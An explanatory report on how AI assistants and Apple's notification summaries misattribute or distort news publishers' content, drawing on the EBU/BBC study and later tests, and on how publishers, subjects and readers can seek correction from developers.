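# Correction and redress when AI assistants misrepresent publishers' content

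## How AI assistants misrepresent publishers, and who is harmed

AI assistants are products that answer questions in generated text. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and search engine features such as Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. When someone asks an assistant about current events, the answer usually draws on the work of news organisations and other publishers, and often names or links to them. Sometimes the answer misrepresents them, for example by attributing a claim to a broadcaster that never made it, or by linking to the right article but distorting what it reported.

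Newspapers and broadcasters make mistakes too, but many have procedures for correcting them: corrections columns, ombudsmen who handle complaints from the public, and press councils, which judge complaints against many titles. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a large study with the BBC. Its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), points to the "robust processes" by which news organisations acknowledge and correct errors, and calls for the same accountability for assistants. Whether developers, the companies that build and run the assistants, should owe anyone such a process depends partly on how the errors arise and whom they hurt.

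### From question to answer

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Its training stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. By then the model has learned from a good deal of news, but it doesn't store the articles for later lookup. For newer information, developers add grounding, in which the system retrieves documents when the user asks a question and the model writes its answer from them. Google's developer documentation describes grounding as a way for Gemini to cite sources "beyond its knowledge cutoff".

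An AI assistant does not search the web for every question. Searching uses computing power and slows the answer, so automated routing determines when to search, and developers do not disclose how the routing works. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article by researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a case in which the routing probably failed. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the raid. The model's training data ended in September 2024, and its reply began "That didn't happen". Two days after the raid, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it ran a search and answered correctly. The researchers infer that the routing had failed the first time, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between.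 They could see only the outputs, but their inference is reasonable. Skipped searches were common a year earlier. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 logged answers from March and April 2025 and found no recorded search behind 15.6% of them, although every assistant was running in search mode.

When an assistant does run a search, it often goes beyond the user's own words. In what Google calls "query fan-out", the model generates a set of related queries and sends them all at once. A question about a weedy lawn might produce separate searches on herbicides and on prevention. The accuracy of the answer depends largely on what these searches return. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots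 and sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search had found nothing adequate. In another 32.7%, it had found a different source on the same topic with different details, and the model reported that source faithfully. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but the models answered from English-language sources, which gave 10–12%.

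Publishers' restrictions also affect what the search finds. The BBC limits crawling by AI companies, and three of the six models almost never cited it, but they still answered many of the questions correctly using other outlets. A publisher's reporting can therefore reach readers secondhand, with no indication of the original source.

Next the model writes the answer, combining the retrieved pages with what it learned in training. In 8.2% of the wrong answers that Suzgun and colleagues classified, the model's prior knowledge or reasoning had overridden the retrieved page, and in 4.5% the model had attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place. Smaller shares came from misreading the right page, confusing dates, or dropping a qualifier such as "proposed". These figures are approximate, because three language models classified the errors and all three agreed on only 54.5% of cases.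 The figures also cover factual errors, not errors in crediting sources. The user's question can also introduce an error. For example, the researchers asked what share of a policy programme the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", when the BBC article had credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. Models often accepted false premises like this.

Along with an answer, Google gives software developers a list of the retrieved pages and a second list that matches parts of the answer, by start and end position, to one or more of those pages. Inline citations come from the second list. The model generates a publisher's name inside a sentence ("according to CBC News") like any other words, so the name and the link can point to different publishers. The links also don't fully show what went into the answer. Google explained in its 2025 guidance for website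 owners that its models identify further supporting pages while they generate a response, which means that a linked page may match a sentence without being its source. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question but cited only three or four.

### The kinds of error

Journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked assistants' answers for the EBU study, and the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the failures they found into several dozen categories. The table below reduces these to seven. Its first six examples come from the study and the toolkit, and date from May and June 2025. The last comes from CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a Tow Center test of eight AI search tools published in March 2025. Developers have since replaced the models involved. The right-hand column is an inference from the steps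 above, since outsiders cannot observe how an assistant produces an answer.

| Error | Example | Likely step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong publisher named | Gemini credited claims about the Los Angeles fires to the Canadian broadcaster CBC; the first link led to the US broadcaster NPR, and none of the five led to CBC | Writing |
| Invented article or link | Gemini gave web addresses for articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that do not exist | Writing or linking |
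| Altered quotation | A union leader's "savage pay cuts" became "drastic pay reductions", still inside quotation marks, in a Perplexity answer that linked a BBC article | Writing |
| Opinion or satire given as fact | Perplexity cited *De Speld*, a Dutch satirical site, on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, with no sign that the site is satirical | Retrieval for satire, writing for opinion |
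| Outdated report given as current | Copilot's answer had a bird flu vaccine trial under way in Oxford, on the strength of a BBC page from 2006 | Retrieval, or a skipped search |
| Source does not support the claim | Perplexity credited the German news site Tagesschau with describing Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian; the linked page contains no such description | Writing or linking |
| Syndicated copy credited | ChatGPT cited Yahoo News for a *USA Today* article that Yahoo had republished | Retrieval |

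An answer misattributes a statement when it names a source that did not make it, or when it omits or misnames the source that did. Wrong names, invented links and syndicated copies are examples. An answer misrepresents a source, in the narrow sense, when it names the right source but distorts what it said, for example by altering a quotation or presenting an opinion as fact. "Misrepresentation" is also the general term for both kinds of error. Citing a source that does not support the claim can be either kind. ChatGPT misattributed precise figures on Chinese exports when it linked two pages that did not contain them. In another answer, it misrepresented an article by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, which it linked for the claim that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary. The article reported that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary.

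The evaluators began each question with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini was repeating that instruction when it named broadcasters it had not linked to. Few ordinary users would add such an instruction. Gemini's answers show that an assistant can name a source without linking to it, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

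AI assistants sometimes credit the wrong publisher for syndicated content. *USA Today* lost credit for its own article, and the Belgian broadcaster RTBF received credit for material that came almost entirely from news agencies. Assistants can also attribute opinions to the wrong source. Gemini's answer on whether Orbán is a dictator listed "critics, including SVT", although SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had only reported the criticism. SVT's evaluator called this "deeply troubling".

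One answer can contain several errors. When asked about Musk's gesture, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as fact, altered the wording of one, and linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of this material. A complaint would have to specify which error it concerned, and Radio France and *The Telegraph* would have different grounds for complaining.

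### Three possible complainants

Errors in an AI answer can damage the reputation of the publisher it names. In BBC research on UK audiences, cited by the EBU, 42% of adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of news contained errors. NRK worried that dead links on divisive topics would make it look as if it had removed articles without explanation. Publishers also want credit and visitors for work they paid for, so a link to a syndicated copy instead of the original matters to them even when the answer is accurate.

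The subject is the person or organisation that a statement is about. ChatGPT produced an answer about Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. According to the answer, Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration. But according to the BBC article that ChatGPT linked, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who checked the answer judged it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and thought it would lead to an editorial complaint. Here the police force is the subject, and its interest is in having the false statement removed, whoever it is attributed to.

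Readers can also be harmed, because they may act on a false answer. After the Maduro raid, Perplexity's reply to *Wired* denied the event and suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen "likely originate from misinformation". CJR argues that such replies risk persuading people who have seen accurate news that someone has manipulated them.

The Merseyside answer harmed all three, but many answers harm only one. A reader who follows the Yahoo link gets the correct article, so only *USA Today* is harmed. In the Maduro case, the harm falls mainly on the reader. Even a true statement can harm its subject. ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian criminal trial, although Norwegian outlets had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age. The EBU classifies this as a breach of journalistic ethics, not an accuracy problem. A procedure that accepts only complaints about false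 statements could not help that victim.

The three may also want different remedies. If OpenAI had responded to a BBC complaint by removing the BBC's name and link from the Merseyside answer, the BBC would have had what it needed. But the police would still have faced the false statement, and readers would have lost the link that let them check it.

Publishers and subjects would recognise an error but rarely see the answer that contains it, so detection is usually left to the reader, who has little chance of spotting it. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

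### Correction, redress and the missing public copy

Correction here means stopping a false statement from recurring and, where possible, telling the people who saw it that it was false. A developer could do the first without the second. Redress is broader and covers everything a complainant may obtain: an answer, reasons, a correction, an apology, compensation, or an appeal to someone else.

Correction and redress both developed around published text. A newspaper prints identical copies of an article, so a person wronged by it can show the text, a press council can read the same words, and the editor can print a correction where roughly the same readers will look. Online, the editor can amend the article and add a note at the end.

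A generated answer has no such common copy. The system composes it for one user, and the next person to ask may receive different wording or a different claim. Google notes that even within its own search engine, AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and so show different answers and links. The EBU evaluators found differences between assistants when they asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as his main targets, while Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT named the European Union. Because the answers came from different assistants, the comparison cannot show that the user's country made the difference, but it does show that two people can ask the same question and get different facts, neither knowing what the other read.

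A complainant has to supply the assistant's statement, which in practice means a screenshot showing the date and the exact question. The complainant cannot find out how many other people received the same statement, and only the developer might be able to trace them. The publisher's own corrections process does not help, because the article was accurate. For example, the BBC's report on Peter Sullivan had the sequence of events right, so the BBC had nothing to correct.

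## How often it happens: the EBU and BBC study and later tests

The case for a correction process is weaker if errors like the one about Merseyside Police are rare. The main attempt to count them is the EBU and BBC study, which tested answers from May and June 2025. The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis". Nine months later, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news, the trade press still relied on the 2025 figures, as in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Tests from 2026 suggest that assistants now get most facts about the news right, but there is much less recent evidence on whether they credit the right source.

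### What the broadcasters measured

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Finland's Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets and a possible 2,760 answers. Refusals, failed attempts and staff absences reduced that to 2,709. The answers were judged by 271 journalists, who also reviewed 353 answers to local questions, which are not included in the main figures.

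The journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the linked pages supported the claims
- the separation of opinion from fact
- editorialising, where the assistant adds a value judgement that readers might ascribe to the broadcaster
- context, meaning whether a non-expert would get a complete picture

For each one, they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answer "don't know". A significant issue materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. An answer with no direct link to any source also counted as a significant sourcing issue.

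By this standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The table gives the rates of significant issues for each assistant. The last two columns are calculated from counts the EBU published.

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Facts (without quotations) | Context |
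|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems and the fewest serious factual errors. It gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to RTVE" beside a link to a different source. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. Excluding Gemini lowers the headline figure, the share of answers with a significant issue, from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a significant sourcing issue from 31% to 18%.

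The rate of errors also varied with the subject of the question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The EBU's press release overstates the finding in its title, which says assistants misrepresent news content "45% of the time". The 45% includes answers whose only fault was missing context or a missing link. A closer measure of harm to publishers is the share of answers that used a participating broadcaster as a source and got its content significantly wrong, which was 15%.

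### Comparison with the BBC's first round

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, with 100 questions. It found significant issues in 51% of answers, and Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025), a summary of the results, reports that 91% had some issue. The BBC's own part of the later multinational study, unlike that study's overall results, is comparable with this test. In that part, 37% of answers had significant issues.

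The first figure is based on 362 answers and the second on 237. In samples of that size, a fall of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance.

In addition, the BBC tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which probably made the later results look worse. But the broadcasters had to settle the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, which assistants are known to struggle with. That may have made the later results look better.

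### Objections to the method

The journalists who assessed the answers worked for the organisations whose content was in question, and the EBU was using the results to press for regulation. The EBU anonymised the assistants, although some journalists may have recognised Perplexity by its long lists of links or Gemini by its frequent naming of broadcasters. Project teams then rechecked every significant issue for evidence. This made exaggeration less likely, because it removed false alarms but did not find errors that the first assessor had missed. However, the people rechecking also worked for these broadcasters, and all of them knew that the answers concerned their own employer.

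The EBU published no measure of how often two journalists agreed on the same answer, so it is harder to judge how consistently they applied the scale. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The EBU suggests several possible reasons, including weaker performance in some languages and remaining differences in how assessors read the scale. There is also no human baseline, because nobody used the same five criteria to rate news articles or a journalist's quick replies to the same 30 questions. Some of those articles and replies would surely have had "significant issues" with context.

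The choice of questions seems fair. The organisers favoured subjects that most of the broadcasters had covered and didn't pick questions for their difficulty. The test conditions were less typical, because many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites and lifted the blocks for the test, which gave the assistants better access than usual. However, the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources probably prompted many of Gemini's false attributions.

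The study also left out paid versions, Google's AI Overviews, which often did not appear for current news questions, and Google's AI Mode, which was not yet available outside the United States. The models it tested are now old, and OpenAI had already replaced the one behind the free ChatGPT by the time the EBU published. The study is good evidence that serious errors were common in every language tested in mid-2025, but it cannot give an error rate for the assistants people use now.

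### Newer tests of accuracy

Suzgun and colleagues ran their six-chatbot test from 9 to 22 February 2026, with 150 new questions a day from BBC services in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question had five answer options and depended on a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or the wording of a quotation. The researchers also told the models to cite their sources and counted how often the models did so.

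| Model | Correct answers | Answers citing at least one web page |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI, older and smaller) | 69.0% | 86.2% |

These are high scores for questions about events reported within the previous day. In 2022, the best systems scored roughly 60% on an earlier test of current news. But real users' questions don't come with five answer options. When the researchers asked the models one day's questions both ways, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them. The models scored 79% in Hindi, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. Models that had scored 88–96% dropped to between 19% and 70% when the researchers added a false premise to the question.

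The BBC's prominence in search results probably raised the scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but it had also written the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok means little. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were available by April 2026, when the researchers used them to grade the free answers.

Google's AI Overviews, which neither study covered, did about as well in another 2026 test. The AI company Oumi checked them for *The New York Times* and found that 91% were accurate.

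Other tests give very different numbers because they count different things. According to *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of the answers Forum AI evaluated contained at least one factual error. The rate was about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. This nearly reverses the order that Suzgun and colleagues found, in which Grok came second and GPT-5 fifth. The model versions may have differed, and Forum AI relied on automated judges it had calibrated itself. A multiple-choice test also checks only one fact per question, whereas Forum AI counted an answer as faulty if anything in it was wrong, so an assistant that writes more has more chances to make an error.

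For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and had people score the answers. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule that applied in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. They were also inconsistent in attributing claims to sources. A right answer after a wrong one doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot has been corrected, since its answers may simply vary.

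Some tests measure whether assistants repeat falsehoods that are already circulating. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on just ten false claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). Chatbots did better in a test by NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR, mostly debunking false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). These tests bear on harm to readers, but they do not measure whether a publisher gets blamed for something it never reported.

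### Why accuracy can rise while attribution stays poor

In the February 2026 test, the models that cited sources most often were not reliably the most accurate. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and came third of six for accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them in nearly every answer and came fifth. Suzgun and colleagues compared the models' rankings for citation and accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, −1 when they are opposite and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31, with a p-value of 0.54, meaning that if citation and accuracy were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than half the time. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

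A citation rate counts links but doesn't show whether the linked pages support the answer. The BBC's two rounds are more informative on that. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while the share with significant sourcing problems stayed at about 47%.

One reason is that a fact usually has many sources, and an assistant can answer correctly from any of them, but fewer sources count as correct credit. The researchers accepted the same fact from any source. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered 90.4% of the questions drawn from BBC stories but never cited the BBC, probably in part because the BBC limits crawling.

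Better searching can improve the facts in an assistant's answer without fixing the source names or links, because those come from other steps. Developers may have little incentive to fix them if the tests they care about grade only the final answer.

In March 2025, the Tow Center tested attribution alone. It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Few people use an assistant this way, and the models are out of date, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. But the later accuracy scores measure something else, so they do not show that the attribution problem has gone away.

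### From a small error rate to a large number

Even a low error rate produces many wrong answers when millions of people ask. According to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), from the UK's communications regulator, a fifth of UK adults now use AI tools to follow the news. The example below adds three assumptions:

- The UK has about 55 million adults, so 11 million of them use AI for news.
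- Each asks one news question a week.
- The answers are wrong 4.4% of the time, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the February 2026 test.

The result is 11,000,000 × 0.044 = 484,000 wrong answers a week, or about 25 million a year. At the average error rate of about 29% that the researchers found when they removed the answer options, the total would be 3.2 million a week. Both totals are proportional to the number of questions per person, which is a guess.

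A single user would notice very few of these errors. At an error rate of 4.4%, someone who asks one question a week would get a wrong answer about once every five months. Suzgun and colleagues point out that users are likely to rely more on a system that fails 5% of the time than on one that fails 30% of the time.

The total includes many wrong answers that would name no publisher or would credit an outlet that really did make the mistake. It also includes repeats of the same error, since thousands of people may ask about the same event and get the same false detail. In Hindi, the researchers found similar wrong answers recurring across all four companies' models. One complaint could therefore prevent many wrong answers if the developer can fix the cause. The number of complaints might also be manageable. If one wrong answer in a thousand led to a complaint, developers together would receive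 about 480 a week from the UK in the first version of the example, and about 3,200 in the second.

### Whom readers blame

Some readers hold publishers responsible for errors in AI news answers. The EBU cites a survey by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos in which UK audiences blamed both the AI providers and the news organisations named in the answers. They reasoned that a trusted source should protect how others represent its work. Publishers have little power to do so, since they rarely see the answers. In the same research, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. People who trust the summary that much may well conclude that a mistake came from the source.

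In the survey's best-known result, 42% of respondents said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary contained errors. That is their own prediction, and it doesn't show how much trust a publisher actually loses after a false attribution. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey of 2,000 people in the UK, offers less direct evidence that publishers could lose trust. Respondents held media brands responsible for AI, even though 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern it. The questions concerned AI in media generally, including publishers' own use of it, so the answers are weak evidence of whom people would blame for a chatbot's mistake.

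Publishers' names also make AI answers more believable, according to a survey described in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), an article in the trade magazine *Press Gazette*. If so, a false credit uses the publisher's reputation to support a claim the publisher never made. Readers could discover the error by opening the link, if there is one, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

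## Complaining to the developer: Apple's summaries of BBC alerts and today's feedback forms

A publisher that finds a false claim under its name can ask the developer to fix it, as the BBC did when it complained to Apple in December 2024. The complaint was about a feature that shortens phone alerts, not an assistant that answers questions, but the harm was of the same kind. A language model wrote a false claim that appeared to readers as BBC news.

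### From the first false alert to the suspension

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI tools for iPhones, iPads and Macs. One of them summarises several recent alerts from an app in a single short notice on the lock screen. As the software developer Simon Willison (2024) understood it, a small language model on the phone writes these summaries. It works from previews of the alerts, so it has little more than a headline for each story.

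Apple's summaries of news alerts contained errors before the feature reached the UK. On 21 November 2024, a summary of alerts from *The New York Times* included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at ProPublica, a US investigative outlet, posted a screenshot of the summary. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot, and the *Times* declined to comment.

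In December, the week Apple launched the feature in the UK, the BBC sent an alert about an "angry outburst outside court" by Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson. Apple's summary read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The two other items in the notification, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which probably made the false one easier to believe. The BBC contacted Apple "to raise this concern and fix the problem", and Apple declined to comment. The complaint was public by 14 December, when Willison wrote about it.

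Two more false summaries appeared under the BBC's name on Friday 3 January 2025. One said that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, hours before he played in the final. The other read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* explained that the claim seemed to come from a story about a different player, João Lucas Reis da Silva. The Nadal summary also correctly said that Littler was about to play in the final, so two people with BBC apps could have received contradictory news about the match on the same day.

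Apple first responded on Monday 6 January, at least 23 days after the complaint. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2025) gives that date for the BBC's report of the reply. Apple promised a software update "in the coming weeks" to make clearer which text its AI had written. It said the summaries were optional and still in beta (a test version), and encouraged users to report any "unexpected" summary.

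The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reports that the National Union of Journalists and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of *The Guardian*, both called on Apple to withdraw the feature. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, objected that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users". A clearer label would at least have shown readers that the BBC had not written the summary, but not whether Mangione had shot himself.

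The errors continued in mid-January, when Apple's summaries of *Washington Post* alerts falsely stated that Pete Hegseth had lost his job as defence secretary and that the Senate had confirmed two cabinet nominees it had not yet voted on. Another false summary appeared under the *Post*'s name the next day, and a day later Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps, according to *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026).

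At first, the suspension applied only to test versions of Apple's software. Apple extended it to the public on 27 January with the iOS 18.3 update (MacRumors, 2025), about six weeks after the BBC's complaint. People who did not install the update presumably kept receiving the summaries.

### The feature's return

Apple brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025. Users could now choose which categories of app to have summarised. Apple put summaries of news alerts in italics and labelled them as its own, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Apple restored the feature for everyone that September. Users who switch on summaries for news apps now see a warning in red text that the summaries may contain errors.

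Apple has explained little about what it changed in the underlying model. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that its writer used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps, but could not recall any since the feature returned. The writer also found no reports of new controversies. Pearl's list of errors, compiled in August 2026, likewise has no entries after January 2025. This suggests that the summaries have improved, but the evidence is weak because summaries differ from phone to phone and readers have no reason to check one that sounds plausible.

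*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, tested Apple's summary model on 200 invented news stories. The model mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when that person was White, and in more than 80% when the person was Hispanic or Asian. Readers would be unlikely to notice this distortion or complain about it, because each summary might be accurate and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them. The test did not use publishers' real alerts, so it gives no error rate for news.

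### What the BBC obtained

The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem. Apple first offered a label, but eventually switched off the summaries for every news app, including those of publishers that had never complained. A BBC spokesperson said it was pleased that Apple had "listened to our concerns". Apple also faced other pressure. RSF and the journalists' union had campaigned against the feature, and the final errors before the suspension involved *The Washington Post*.

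Apple did not tell the people who had seen the false alerts that the alerts were false, or offer to do so in any of its statements, so the BBC did not get a full correction. In its note to users with iOS 18.3, Apple called the summaries "temporarily unavailable" and gave no reason. Readers who had believed that Mangione shot himself had to learn otherwise from the news, including the BBC's reports on Apple's mistake.

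Apple might have had trouble working out which users had seen which summaries, because if each phone wrote its own, as Willison understood, there may have been no central record. But Apple did not need a record to send a general notice to everyone who used the feature. The red warning it added later shows that it can display a message to those users.

Apple also gave the BBC little explanation. It said publicly of the suspension that it was "working on improvements". It did not explain how its summary had turned an outburst outside court into a shooting, or disclose how many reports it had received from users. It may have told the BBC more in private, but other publishers could not have learned from that.

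When Apple offered only a label, the BBC and the feature's critics could not appeal to an independent body with the power to order more, so they had to press their case in public. The people described in the summaries were in an even weaker position. For example, one summary made a false claim about Nadal's private life, and Apple did not correct it or apologise to him in its public statements.

### Whether a smaller publisher could have managed it

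A small publisher would probably not have achieved the same result alone. The BBC has a large audience to notice errors and reporters to cover the dispute, and well-known critics supported its complaint. Even so, the BBC waited more than three weeks for a reply. An analysis in the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* described the suspension as a rare U-turn by a company that often doesn't respond to criticism at all.

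A journalist made the *New York Times* error public three weeks before the Mangione alert, but Apple still launched the feature in the UK. This suggests that one screenshot was not enough to stop the launch, even when it involved a famous newspaper and a head of government. It doesn't show that Apple would have ignored a complaint from the *Times*, because the newspaper may not have made one.

The BBC's complaint was also unusually easy to prove. The original alert was one sentence long, the summary was even shorter, and the BBC could publish the two together. Apple had written the summary and displayed it under the BBC's name, so it could hardly dispute whose mistake it was. When an assistant's answer misrepresents a publisher's content, the publisher may first have to show which of several linked pages the assistant used, and the developer can suggest that the user's question caused the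 error.

### Reporting an error today

Most complaints now start with a button or a form. The table sets out what Apple and OpenAI tell users about reporting a bad response. For Perplexity, it draws on Gomez's *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?* OpenAI's entry dates from July 2026.

| Company | How to report | What the user provides | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
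| Apple | "Report a Concern" button | A category and optional details, while the response is on screen | Evaluates it and may use it to improve products, for example by training models |
| OpenAI | Thumbs-down button, or a web form for content that may break the law or OpenAI's terms | An issue chosen from a list, such as "Safety or Legal concern", and further details | May review it and may filter out unreliable sources |
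| Perplexity | Flag icon, support ticket or email | The web address of the query, the error and the expected result | Uses it to improve answers |

Staff may reply to some reports, particularly at Perplexity, which users can email. But none of the three companies promises on these pages to answer the complainant, meet a deadline, give reasons or hear an appeal.

The design of Apple's reporting system makes it difficult for the company to reply. According to Apple's *Report a Concern & Privacy*, the company files most reports under a random identifier that it does not link to the user's account. This protects users' privacy, but Apple has no obvious way to write back unless the user adds contact details. Users who report a ChatGPT answer they received through an Apple device can let Apple pass the report to OpenAI. Apple first removes the user's name and email address, so OpenAI could not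 easily reply either.

The button also works only for someone who has the response on screen, so a publisher with only a reader's screenshot cannot use it. Perplexity's form suits publishers better because the query's web address identifies the exact answer and the "expected result" lets the publisher supply the right version. Perplexity's page includes misinformation and outdated information among its examples of errors. It doesn't mention crediting the wrong publisher, but a complainant could describe that in the report.

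OpenAI's procedure is poorly suited to errors like the one about Merseyside Police, in which ChatGPT linked to an accurate BBC article but got the order of events wrong. It is unclear whether the web form covers a mistake about when an investigation began, because such a mistake doesn't obviously break the law or OpenAI's terms. The remedy OpenAI describes, stopping ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources, would not help when the source was accurate.

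Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also have rating buttons in their assistants. Whether Google's buttons are enough was disputed when the UK's competition regulator drew up its 2026 rule for the company. The buttons take almost no effort to press and can help developers find errors that many users report. But a complainant who hears nothing back cannot tell whether the developer corrected the error, rejected the report or never read it.

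Publishers can also withhold their content. OpenAI's FAQ, *Publishers and Developers*, explains that publishers must allow the company's search crawler if they want ChatGPT to include their pages in summaries. Blocking the crawler does not correct anything already attributed to the publisher. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, may also still show a blocked page's link and title if the company finds the address elsewhere.

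### Licensing partners

Many publishers have signed contracts licensing their work to developers for payment. A contract could name a person to contact about errors and set a deadline for fixing them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search function in 2024, it said it had "carefully listened to feedback" from news organisations with such agreements. Those organisations therefore had some access to the company that other publishers lacked.

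The Tow Center asked ChatGPT to identify the sources of 200 quotations, and 153 of the answers were partly or entirely wrong, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024). The Decoder reported that ChatGPT often misquoted or misrepresented the *New York Post* and *The Atlantic*, although both were covered by agreements with OpenAI. Mat Honan, the editor of *MIT Technology Review*, complained of having "so little recourse" when ChatGPT credited a copied article instead of the original. OpenAI replied that it was working with partners to improve its citations. OpenAI has since replaced the models involved, so the test does not indicate today's error rate, but it shows that a licence did not by itself give publishers control over how ChatGPT presented their work.

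In August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Apple was negotiating to use publishers' news in its voice assistant, Siri. According to Pearl's account of that report, Apple wants contracts lasting several years, has a budget that may reach nine figures, and would pay each publisher according to how much of its content users receive. Pearl mentions no terms on accuracy or correction.

Paying publishers by use could still help with complaints. Apple would have to record how often it served each publisher's content, and if those records covered individual answers, they could show which source an answer had used. A publisher could negotiate a contract that included access to these records and a deadline for corrections. Readers and people like Nadal would not be parties to the contract, so they would have no right to enforce it.

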